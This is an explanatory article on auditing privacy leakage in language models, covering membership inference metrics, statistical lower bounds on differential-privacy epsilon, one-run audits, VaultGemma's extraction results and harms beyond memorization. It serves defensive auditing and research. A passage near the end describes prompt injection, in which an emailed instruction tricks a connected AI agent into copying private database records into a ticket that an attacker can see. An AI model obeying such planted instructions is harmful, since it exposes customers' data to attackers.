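AUC averages over all records and all thresholds. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. That attack would expose 600 of the company's 60,000 customers, but with 2,000 canaries the company could not distinguish an AUC of 0.505 from chance.

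An attack that confidently identifies a few training records can have the same area under the ROC curve (AUC) as one that does very slightly better than guessing on every record and exposes nobody. The true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR) distinguishes the two attacks.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain about 1% of members, guesses on the rest | 0.505 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
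| Very slightly better than guessing on everyone | 0.505 | 1.05% | 0.11% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first attack identifies eleven times as many members as random guessing, and the second identifies barely more than guessing.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this case with a real attack. The researchers trained an image classifier on half of a standard image dataset and ran the simple loss attack on it. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right. It could reliably identify non-members, but it found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

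They recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve of TPR against FPR on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible. FPRs above 50% are useless to an attacker but account for more than half of a typical AUC, so a high AUC can mislead too. For example, the EZ attack on Enron emails and spam had an AUC of 0.886 but caught few members at an FPR of 1%.

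The number of non-members limits how low an FPR the company can use. With 1,000 held-back canaries, an FPR of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so one odd email could change the result. The company therefore uses 1%, which allows ten false alarms.

### From two error rates to a lower bound on ε

The definition of differential privacy (DP) applies to any set of possible models, so an auditor can choose the set of models for which the attack flags a particular canary. If D includes the canary and D′ does not, the probability that training on D produces such a model is the TPR, and the probability for D′ is the FPR. The definition then becomes

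TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking the logarithm gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

At ε = 2 and a negligible δ, for example, no attack with an FPR of 1% can have a TPR above 7.4%. If an attack does better, ε must be higher than 2.

The same argument applied to the canaries that the attack does not flag gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)). *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for generating synthetic data, calculates both bounds and keeps the larger one. The second bound is useful when an attack is better at ruling people out than at picking them out, as the loss attack on the image classifier was.

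In the hypothetical example, the company fixes a threshold before checking which canaries were planted. The attack flags 300 of the 1,000 planted canaries and 10 of the 1,000 held-back ones, so the TPR is 30% and the FPR is 1%. The first formula gives ln(0.30 / 0.01) = ln 30, or about 3.4, and the second gives about 0.35. Subtracting δ, which is 10⁻⁸, doesn't visibly change either result.

The company trained without DP, so it has no guarantee to check against 3.4. Still, if the two rates were exact, any valid ε for this training procedure would have to be at least 3.4.

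### Confidence intervals and the cap from sample size

The rates are estimates from a limited number of canaries. Ten false alarms in 1,000 could easily have been six or fifteen. Auditors usually allow for this with Clopper–Pearson intervals, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes. These intervals give the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count.

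For 300 out of 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 27.2% to 32.9%. For 10 out of 1,000, it runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. To be cautious, the auditor combines the low end for the TPR with the high end for the FPR:

ln(0.272 / 0.0183) ≈ 2.7

Each of these two ends has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong in the direction that makes the bound too high, so the bound of 2.7 has at least 95% confidence if the canaries behave like independent trials. If the company repeated the whole audit many times, at most 5% of its bounds would exceed the true ε.

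Most of the drop from 3.4 to 2.7 comes from the FPR, because a rate estimated from ten events is much less precise than one estimated from 300. Adding held-back canaries therefore tightens the bound more than adding planted ones. The bound also depends on the confidence level. In the GPT-2 audits by Panda and colleagues, going from 95% to 99% lowered the average bound for new-token canaries from 0.97 to 0.77, and the bound for random tokens to zero.

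Sample size also limits the ε that can be certified, however strong the attack. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. With no false alarms among 1,000 held-back canaries, the FPR could be as high as 0.3%, so even a TPR of 100% would certify an ε of only ln(1 / 0.003), or about 5.8. (With the slightly stricter pair of intervals used above, the limit is 5.6.) To certify an ε of 8, the company would need about 9,000 held-back canaries with no false alarms.

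A result near the cap therefore means that the attack succeeded almost completely. The true ε could be far higher than 5.8, and for a model trained without DP it may not be finite.

### Many canaries in one training run

Those intervals are calculated as if each canary were a separate experiment, but all 2,000 were scored on a model from the same run. If the learning rate was too high in the last few steps, the model might have forgotten many canaries at once. A thousand canaries from one run would then provide less information than a thousand runs with one canary each, so the intervals may be too narrow.

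*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) introduced a way to get provably valid bounds from a single training run. Earlier researchers had scored many canaries in one run, but without proving that the resulting bounds were valid. The new method counts correct guesses instead of estimating two separate rates, and relies on the randomness of the coin flips that decided which canaries to plant.

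For the company's pairs of canaries, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before seeing the model, an auditor has a 50% chance of guessing which canary in a pair was planted.
2. If training is private with parameter ε and δ is zero, the model can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1).
3. This limit holds even if the auditor already knows the results of all the other coin flips, because DP compares datasets that differ only in this pair.
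4. The number of correct guesses among r pairs therefore cannot tend to be higher than the number of heads from r independent flips of a coin with that bias.

The third step shows that the limit applies to each guess no matter how the scores depend on each other. When δ is above zero, the proof adds an error term of at most 2mδ for m coin flips.

To get a lower bound at 95% confidence, the auditor finds the largest ε for which the probability of at least that many correct guesses is 5% or less. Suppose the company's 310 flagged canaries all come from different pairs. The company then has 310 guesses, 300 of them right, and abstains on the other 690 pairs. The formula gives a lower bound of about 2.9, slightly higher than 2.7 because the method uses its 5% allowance for error on one count instead of dividing it between two rates. The company should report 2.9, since this bound remains valid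 for canaries that share a training run.

The cap stays the same. With 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound on ε is 5.8. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) shows how this cap can make an audit miss a privacy failure. As a check, its auditors removed all the noise from a private algorithm, so that it no longer protected anyone. They then made 100 guesses about 200 canaries. Every guess was right, yet they could not reject a claim of ε = 4. An algorithm that met that claim would allow up to 98.2% of guesses to be right on average, and at that rate 100 correct guesses in a row would happen about one time in six.

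One-run audits can also fall short for reasons that more canaries will not fix. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate three of them with toy algorithms that have no privacy at all:

- An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record in full. The auditor can be certain about that record but has to guess on all the others, and one correct guess is no statistical evidence.
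- An algorithm occasionally publishes its whole dataset and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably miss the disaster.
- An algorithm publishes only whether the sum of its inputs is odd or even. Someone who knows every input but one can work out the last, while an auditor who randomised all of them learns nothing about any single one.

The last case is an extreme form of the interference between canaries that makes one-run bounds weaker than bounds from repeated training.

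The conversion itself causes a further loss, because Steinke and his co-authors allow for the worst algorithm that satisfies a given ε and δ. Private training usually uses DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on a training step and then adds noise drawn from a bell curve. It allows fewer correct guesses than the worst case. *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) accounts for this with f-DP, a form of DP that limits the TPR at every FPR instead of using a single pair of ε and δ. The auditor proposes curves of these limits, tests whether each is compatible with the number of correct guesses, and converts the strictest curve that passes into a lower bound on ε.

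In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on an image classifier trained using DP-SGD with a guarantee of ε = 8. They also tried their own method, which fits bell curves to the canary scores instead of turning each score into a yes-or-no guess.

| Method | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| Correct guesses, worst-case algorithm | about 3.3 |
| Correct guesses, f-DP curve | about 4.7 |
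| Bell curves fitted to the scores | about 6.7 |

The training set-up was the same each time, so someone who saw only the first figure might have thought the guarantee was much too cautious. The two higher bounds rely on more assumptions about how the training works. Agrawal and colleagues also let the auditor see the noisy update at every training step, which nobody who downloads the company's weights can see. Because the company trained without DP-SGD, it has no theoretical curve to propose, and the plain count of correct guesses is the safer choice.

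### Reporting μ instead of ε

Many recent audits summarise an attack by μ, the distance between two bell curves. Suppose an attacker sees a single number for each record, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 for non-members and on μ for members, both with a standard deviation of 1. He flags everything above a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then Φ⁻¹(FPR) = −t and Φ⁻¹(TPR) = μ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

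μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

For the company's attack, Φ⁻¹(0.30) is −0.52 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so μ is about 1.8. With the cautious ends of the two intervals, it is about 1.5. If the bell curves describe the attack well, a μ of 1.8 implies a TPR of about 10% at an FPR of 0.1% and about 70% at an FPR of 10%.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that developers should state DP guarantees this way. A single pair of ε and δ can make a guarantee look much weaker than it is. They describe a DP-SGD model for which no attack with an FPR of 10% can have a TPR above 61%. Someone who knew only the model's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ could conclude only that the TPR was below 99.95%.

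They add that ε values at different δ are not comparable. A realistic algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Developers often choose δ based on the size of their dataset, so this problem often arises when comparing models trained on different amounts of data. Reporting a single μ avoids it. By their measure of error, μ matched the exact privacy curve of the DP-SGD model to within 0.1%, while the usual (ε, δ) pair was off by 21.7%.

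Another advantage of μ for audits is that it tends to vary less with the threshold than the bound on ε does. Mitchell and colleagues say this holds except at extreme thresholds, where the result depends on a handful of records. They therefore ignore any threshold that leaves fewer than 30 canaries on either side. They also add 0.5 to each count, so that a perfect attack gives a large but finite μ. With the same adjustment, the highest μ the company could measure using its canaries is about 6.6.

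μ assumes a particular shape for the curve relating true and false positive rates. The match that Gomez and colleagues found is for training that adds bell-curve noise. For the Laplace mechanism, an older DP method with differently shaped noise, ε alone fits slightly better. A model trained without DP need not follow any particular curve. The attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses on the rest has a μ of 0.80 at an FPR of 0.1% but only 0.05 at an FPR of 10%. Reporting only the second figure would hide the exposed customers just as the AUC did.

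The assumption matters even more if the company converts μ into ε. A formula that Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, give for exact bell curves links the two:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For μ = 1.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 8.8, compared with 3.4 from the direct formula for the same canaries. The difference comes from the far end of the bell curve, where the FPR is much too low to measure with 1,000 canaries. The company can report μ as a readable summary of the attack, but it should take its lower bound on ε from the correct guesses. It should also publish the four counts of flagged and unflagged canaries so that anyone can calculate either number.

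### Which datasets count as neighbours

An ε also depends on whether neighbouring datasets differ because one record is added or removed (add/remove) or because one record is replaced with another (which many papers call substitution). Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so an add/remove guarantee of ε implies a replacement guarantee of at most 2ε, with δ multiplied by 1 + e^ε.

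The two definitions protect different secrets. If an attacker wants to know whether Anna was a customer, add/remove is the right comparison. If he already knows that she was and wants to know which of two phone numbers she gave, the datasets to compare both contain her email and differ only in the number. With an add/remove guarantee of ε = 1, an attacker who starts at 50% confidence can reach at most 73% on the first question, but possibly as high as 88% on the second.

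In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the difference between add/remove and replacement guarantees matters in practice. They trained models with DP and had an attacker work out which of two versions of a record each model had trained on. The measured leakage could exceed the add/remove guarantee but was consistent with the replacement guarantee. Most DP software, including the widely used library Opacus, reports the add/remove figure, so a developer protecting details inside known customers' emails may overestimate the protection. Doubling ε is a safe correction but often too pessimistic. Calculating the replacement guarantee directly gives a smaller figure.

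The design of an audit determines which kind of ε it measures. The company flips one coin per pair, and a different result would have replaced one fake customer with another, so its bound of 2.9 is for replacement. If it had flipped a separate coin for each of the 2,000 canaries, the bound would have been for add/remove. To compare 2.9 with an add/remove guarantee, the company has to halve it to about 1.4. Otherwise, a correct DP system could appear to have a bug. For example, a system with an add/remove guarantee of ε = 2 may have a replacement ε of up to 4, so a paired bound of 2.9 would not contradict the guarantee.

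### The bias from picking the best result

If an auditor tries many attacks and thresholds and reports the highest bound, that bound is more likely to be too high than its 95% confidence level implies. Each bound at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of being too high. If 20 independent bounds each had a 5% chance, the probability that at least one was too high would be 64%. Thresholds applied to the same scores give overlapping results, so the true probability is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

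Dorseuil and colleagues found this mistake in many published audits. When they recalculated the results, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the proven upper limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds that were 5% to 93% smaller. The mistake had gone unnoticed because most audits are so loose that even an inflated bound stays below the proven limit. The company has no proven limit to compare against, so nothing would reveal an inflated bound.

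One-run audits have a similar problem because the auditor can try different numbers of guesses. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for audits, demonstrates its f-DP method on artificial scores. It plots the bound for many numbers of correct guesses and selects the highest, 5.356. This is useful for exploring the data, but the selected bound no longer holds with the stated confidence.

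One simple correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowance for error by the number of bounds the auditor tried. *Canaries in the Bank* does this by naming its attacks in advance and sharing a total allowance of 5% among the attacks, their canaries and the error rates for each. The other simple correction is to use half the canaries for choosing and the other half for measuring, as in any comparison of several attacks.

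If the company had found its 300 correct guesses out of 310 by choosing the best of 20 combinations, the Bonferroni correction would give each combination an allowance of 0.25%, and the bound would fall from 2.9 to about 2.6. If it had instead chosen the combination on half of the pairs and then got 150 of 155 guesses right on the other half, the bound would also be about 2.6. Splitting becomes the better choice as the number of combinations grows, because the reduction in the bound from using half the pairs does not depend on how many combinations the auditor tried. Splitting also works when the auditor adjusted the attack informally and can't say how many versions they tried.

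This correction applies to the confidence bound, but simple estimates have the same bias. Mitchell and colleagues report the highest μ over all the thresholds they allow, so their figures are estimates of leakage rather than certified minimums. The bias should be small when μ is large and there are thousands of canaries, but it could make a model that leaks nothing appear to leak slightly.

### What each number must carry

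An ε or a TPR describes one attacker in one test, and changing the attacker can change the result as much as changing the model. Using the same one-run method on image classifiers with a guarantee of ε = 4, researchers obtained a lower bound on ε of 1.8 when the auditor could see every training step and about 1.3 when the auditor could see only the final model. Pradhan and colleagues therefore state, for each of their attacks, whether the attacker knows the target record, the type of data, the model's architecture and the training settings. Audits of language models can do the same, and should also report the number of queries and the amount of computation, since fewer people can run an attack that takes 16 days of training than one that takes ten minutes.

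The privacy unit needs the same care. The company's bound applies to a fake customer with eight identical emails. Because ε for a group of eight emails can be up to eight times the ε for one, the audit gives a lower bound of only about 0.36 for a single email. This bound is valid but very weak, and it doesn't mean that single emails are safe.

The company's result for membership inference could then look like this (all figures are invented).

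| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Counts | The attack flagged 300 of 1,000 planted canaries and 10 of 1,000 held-back ones |
| Attack strength | TPR of 30% (95% interval 27% to 33%) at an FPR of 1% (0.5% to 1.8%); μ of about 1.8 |
| Lower bound | ε of at least 2.9 at 95% confidence, from 300 correct guesses out of 310 |
| Highest possible bound | 5.8, with 1,000 pairs |
| Selection | One attack, with a threshold fixed in advance |
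| Access | The final weights, including exact token probabilities |
| Prior knowledge | The full text of each canary, and the original open model |
| Queries | 4,000: each canary once through each of the two models |
| Computing cost | Ten minutes on one graphics processor, with no extra training |
| Privacy unit | One customer, represented by eight identical emails |
| Neighbouring datasets | One customer replaced by another |

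Without these details, comparing even two audits by the same company can be misleading. Suppose the company fine-tunes a new model next year, but plants only 100 canaries and holds back another 100. The attack flags 30 of the planted canaries and one of the others, almost the same rates as before. With so few guesses, the lower bound on ε drops from 2.9 to 1.8, although the new model may leak just as much as the old one.

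## Why a clean audit can miss real leakage

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open language model with a billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch under differential privacy (DP), with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the usual extraction test, run on about a million passages of training text, detected no memorization. All the Gemma models trained without DP had detectable amounts.

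Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) ran nearly the same test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that they say each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the passages exactly.

### The same test on different passages

Both teams gave the model 50 tokens from a passage and compared its output with the next 50. Diwan and colleagues also tested three models trained without DP, and gave two of the models five tries per passage.

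| Model | Exact, one try | Within 10% of the tokens, one try | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not given |

The two tests differed mainly in which passages they used. Google spread its sample evenly across the sources of its training data, and most passages chosen that way probably occur only once or a few times. Diwan and colleagues looked for repeated text, which models memorize much more readily.

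If the sample was random, a result of zero in a million is also consistent with a true memorization rate as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so VaultGemma could have memorized about 390,000 passages and still passed. Both results can be right if passages as easy to extract as those in the second test make up less than about 0.004% of the training text.

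Even a small share of the text can matter to the people it describes. An overall extraction rate would mostly reflect passages that occur once, so besides testing every email, the hypothetical company should report separate rates for passages that occur once, a few times and many times.

### What repetition does to the guarantee

On its *VaultGemma* page, Google DeepMind describes the model as trained "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples". The guarantee behind this description covers one sequence at a time. Google drew more heavily on its better sources, so a single document could enter the training data up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Google then combined short documents and split long ones to fill sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the same sequence occurred twice, each copy counted as a separate privacy unit.

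Sinha and McKenna (2025), two of VaultGemma's developers, explain in their announcement that the model has therefore essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many.

A bound for several copies follows from applying the DP definition repeatedly. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome, such as a model that outputs Anna's phone number, when no sequence contains the number. Let P₁ be the probability when one sequence contains it, and so on. Each added sequence can raise the probability only to a limited extent:

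P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₀ + δ

P₂ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₀ + δ × (1 + e^ε)

After k steps, ε has become kε, and δ has become

δₖ = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) uses this form, which gives a smaller δ than the first section's simpler conversion for whole users. For seven copies at VaultGemma's settings, it gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.00002.

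The table applies the formula to two attackers. The first starts out 50% sure that the text was in the training data. The second has one guess at a random ten-digit number. (The belief column ignores δ.)

| Sequences containing the text | ε | δ | Highest belief the first attacker can reach | Highest chance that the second guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 88% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
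| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9999% | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | Almost 100% | 1 in 18 |
| 13 | 26 | Above 1 | No limit | No limit |

With seven copies, the guarantee no longer usefully protects against membership inference. It still limits extraction of the number, because the attacker has to find one value among ten billion instead of choosing between two answers. With 13 copies, the converted δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits either attack.

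These are upper limits, and real training may leak far less. Che and colleagues fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410m under DP guarantees from ε = 0.05 to ε = 16, planting each canary up to eight times, and extracted none of the canaries. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how much training on a canary improved the model's prediction of it. The score never exceeded 0.006 with DP, but without DP it rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight.

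Part of the gap comes from the conversion. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the standard conversion allows a score of up to 0.762 for two copies, but Che and colleagues prove that the maximum is 0.632.

Seven copies of a document can't explain everything that VaultGemma reproduced. One of its exact completions was the second half of a hash, a code that nobody could guess from the first half. With seven copies, the guarantee would limit the chance of this to about 2 in 100,000. But the limit of seven applies to copies of one document, and many different documents can share a passage. The hash came from a snippet that web developers paste into their pages to load a common piece of software, so it probably occurred in far more than 13 different documents.

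The same guarantee would also not limit leakage of Anna's phone number if her 20 signed emails ended up in 20 different sequences. Sinha and McKenna recommend user-level DP when data can be assigned to users, as the company's emails can.

### How much weight the 7.6% can bear

Diwan and colleagues did not run the same test on comparable text that VaultGemma was not trained on, so some of the 7.6% may be predictable text rather than memorized text. Without that comparison, the memorized share is unknown. It is not necessarily zero, because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a passage can fail such a comparison and still have been memorized. The hash is stronger evidence than the average because a model could not produce it from general knowledge of language.

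The number of copies in VaultGemma's training data is also unknown because Google has not published that data. Diwan and colleagues assume that it overlaps with the Pile, but sources disagree even on the count within the Pile. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes 1,000 passages from the same benchmark as each occurring only once in the training data, which contradicts the minimum of five.

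Each prefix in the benchmark must have only one continuation in the Pile, according to Google's description, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces as *Training Data Extraction Challenge*. This may have caused the confusion, since a passage can occur many times and always continue in the same way. The same description calls the passages "somewhat easy-to-extract" because Google selected text that another model, GPT-Neo, could already reproduce. The 7.6% is therefore not an estimate for repeated text in general.

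The comparison with Gemma 2 2B probably exaggerates the benefit of DP. VaultGemma's extraction rate was 30% lower, but the model has half as many parameters, and smaller models usually memorize less. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size as VaultGemma and had a rate of 10.7%, but its training data was different. VaultGemma also predicts text less well than current models trained without DP. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2, while Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8. A weaker model completes fewer predictable passages, which lowers its extraction rate even if it has memorized just as much.

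Much of the extracted text may not be private. Besides the web snippet, the published examples include template code that comes with new iPhone apps. Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal details by sending 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". Two replies contained details that matched those of real people on the public web. But the prompts combined six templates with ten first names, so only 60 different prompts were possible. Because the model always returned its most likely answer, a repeated prompt would get the same reply, and the two matches could be one reply counted twice. Diwan and colleagues say this result is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

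The study shows that VaultGemma can reproduce long passages word for word, including at least one that it could hardly have inferred. Someone who read only the first test would not have expected this. The study does not show that VaultGemma's guarantee failed or that the model leaked anyone's secrets.

### Memorized text that nobody can extract

One test would not be enough even with better passages, because memorization and extraction are different quantities. Che and colleagues compare them mathematically. They measure memorization by the average change in a model's score on a text when that text replaces another one in the training data. The score can be any measure that lies between 0 and 1, such as the probability the model gives to the correct tokens. They measure extraction by the chance that an attacker's list of guesses contains the secret.

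DP limits both. With δ = 0, the change in the score can be at most

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.96 at ε = 4. The chance of extraction can be at most e^ε times the chance of guessing the secret without the model. But without DP, a low value for one measure does not guarantee a low value for the other.

A model can memorize a secret that is still hard to extract. Suppose the company's model learns that each digit of Anna's ten-digit phone number is one of four equally likely digits. The probability of each correct digit rises from 10% to 25%, which lowers the loss by about 0.92 per digit. A membership test could easily detect this. But there are still 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible numbers. An attacker would need about 2.4 million tries for a 90% chance of extracting the right one, far more than the 100,000 that the company's extraction test allows.

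Che and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-410m with secrets that had 256 equally likely endings. A loss-based test perfectly separated the planted text from text the model had not seen, but the model's most likely output was wrong, and a list of 16 guesses contained the right ending in only one of 16 trials. Che and colleagues designed the training data to cause this, and nobody knows how often ordinary training does the same. Hayes and colleagues found records that LiRA could detect but few attackers could extract, which suggests that milder versions occur.

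Che and colleagues hid secrets in models they controlled and found that standard audits could miss them even when an attacker could recover them word for word. Every audit they tried, including LiRA, missed at least one planted leak. A clean result from only membership tests, or only extraction tests, may therefore have little to do with how much the model leaks.

### Secrets that are too easy to guess

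An extraction test also needs secrets that are hard to guess, because a model can complete an easy one without having memorized anything.

Che and colleagues calculate how hard a secret has to be before extracting it can count as evidence against a DP guarantee. They measure difficulty in bits, as H = −log₂(probability of the most likely value). An attacker with m guesses and no access to the model succeeds with a probability of at most m × 2⁻ᴴ. Access to a model trained with DP can multiply this by at most e^ε, again ignoring δ. To keep the result below a chosen level τ, the secret needs

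e^ε × m × 2⁻ᴴ ≤ τ

H ≥ ε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

For ε = 4, one guess and τ = 10%, the threshold is 5.77 + 3.32 = 9.09 bits. A test of this threshold used Pythia-410m, fine-tuned at ε = 4, with canaries of varying difficulty. Guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it, although with so few canaries the true rate above it could be as high as 7.4%. The test extracted no canaries from the fine-tuned model in either group.

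Below the threshold, an auditor who did not know the guessing rate might have reported the 32% success rate as serious leakage. Subtracting the guessing rate would correct this, but a real leak of one or two percentage points could then be too small to distinguish from noise. Membership tests don't have this problem, because they compare how well the model predicts secrets it has and has not trained on. Their AUC was close to 1 above and below the threshold.

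The difficulty of guessing a secret should be measured over the whole set of possible secrets, not for the one the auditor planted. Suppose 10% of people choose 1234 as their code. A canary with the code 8068 may look hard to guess, but the set has a difficulty of only 3.3 bits because an attacker would try 1234 first. In one experiment, Che and colleagues found that 140 of 240 canaries looked hard enough when judged by how surprising each planted text was, but fell below the threshold when judged by the difficulty of the whole set.

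The company's random ten-digit order numbers have a difficulty of 33.2 bits. With 100,000 guesses and τ = 10%, they could test a guarantee of up to about ε = 9 for one fake customer. Random four-digit codes would be useless with that many guesses, because an attacker could try all 10,000 of them.

### What an audit of fine-tuning alone leaves out

The company's tests subtract what the original open model could already predict. This is the right way to measure what fine-tuning added, but it can hide leakage of text that was in both stages of training. Suppose Anna also posted her complaint on a public forum and the original model memorized it. Fine-tuning on her email would then change the loss very little, so the reference score would be low. The extraction test would also exclude the passage, because the original model could complete it too. Yet anyone who downloaded the company's model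 could extract it.

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* examines how the two stages interact. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1B under DP on data from the Pile, which the model had already trained on, and on two unrelated collections, English chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles. They used four fine-tuning methods, including LoRA and training all the weights. The table shows the average AUC of two membership attacks at ε = 8. The stronger attack, RMIA, used a reference model fine-tuned in the same way as the target. The simpler one used the original Pythia 1B as its reference.

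| Fine-tuning data | RMIA, similar fine-tuned reference | Simpler attack, original model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages from the pretraining data | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Unseen passages from the same book collection | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Average for all data from pretraining sources | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Average for unrelated data | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The attacks worked better on data that resembled the pretraining data. Passages the model had already trained on were about as easy to detect as similar passages it had not seen. An auditor who only checked for exact overlap with the pretraining data would therefore miss part of the risk.

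The choice of attack affected the measured leakage more than the choice of data did. When all the weights were trained on Enron emails, RMIA had an AUC of 0.91, while the simpler attack had 0.59. An auditor who had only the original model, and so relied on the simpler attack, might have thought the leakage was slight.

The RMIA figures, however, are higher than the privacy guarantee should allow. At ε = 0.1, an attacker guessing which of two records was in the training data can be right at most about 55% of the time, even if ε doubles because one record replaces another. No attack should therefore have an average AUC much above 0.55, but the study reports 0.64 for data from pretraining sources and 0.61 for unrelated data. One possible reason is that the reference model trained on a different part of the same dataset, which may have included the test's non-members and so inflated the AUC.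 The simpler attack avoids this problem because the original model's training ended before anyone split the data. Its results point in the same direction, but the difference between 0.55 and 0.51 is small.

Fine-tuning with DP also does little to remove what a model memorized during pretraining. With three of the four methods, the fine-tuned models usually still reproduced more than 460 memorized passages. The fourth, prefix tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs to the model's layers, reduced the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1. VaultGemma's developers warn that calling a model private because its fine-tuning used DP can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data.

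The study therefore recommends separate audits of pretraining and fine-tuning, a joint audit of both, and a test of how much pretraining text leaks after fine-tuning. The joint audit fits the company best, because an attacker can download both the original model and the new one. The company should also keep a list of customer details that both models can complete, because it would be distributing those leaks even though it did not cause them.

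### Harms that need no memorization

A model can also reveal things about people whose data it never trained on. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that researchers have neglected these harms. They used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of harm each addressed.

| Subject | Share of papers |
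|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of users' chats, for example by the provider | 43.6% |
| Inferring personal traits | 5.8% |
| Leaks through AI agents and connected documents | 2.0% |
| Gathering scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% |

Language models can infer a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary writing that mentions none of them. They can also infer location from images. In April 2025, people uploaded photographs of dimly lit bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place. If Anna writes in a new email that she missed a parcel because she couldn't leave the ward during her night shift, the company's model could infer that she probably works in a hospital. This inference comes from general patterns, so the canaries wouldn't reveal it and a DP guarantee wouldn't limit it.

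AI systems that search the web can also collect facts that would take a person hours to find. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case where ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are often answers to websites' security questions, so this detail could help someone break into an account.

Other leaks depend on what a firm connects to the model. The firms that download the company's model will give it their own customers' emails, and some may let it look up orders in a database. An attacker could then send an email containing instructions that trick the system into revealing another customer's records. Mireshghallah and Li describe an incident in which an attacker used this technique to make an AI agent copy private data from a database into a ticket that the attacker could see. Testing the weights for memorized text would not have revealed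 the weakness, because the data was in the database.

The number of papers on a subject reflects how much attention researchers give it, not how much harm it causes, and many of the examples of neglected harms come from news reports and single incidents. Mireshghallah and Li consider word-for-word leakage of pretraining text an overrated threat, but they regard the risk of memorization from fine-tuning, as in the company's case, as real.

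## Why a high audit score can overstate what attackers can do

In the hypothetical company's membership test, the attack flagged 300 of the 1,000 planted emails and raised ten false alarms. Someone who downloads the model could pick out 30% of the company's customers only if they had most of what the auditor had, and few people do.

Mitchell and colleagues deliberately give their simulated attacker at least as much power and information as a real one might have. This makes a low score more reassuring, but a high score may come from an attack that nobody outside the company could carry out.

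### What the auditor has and who else could have it

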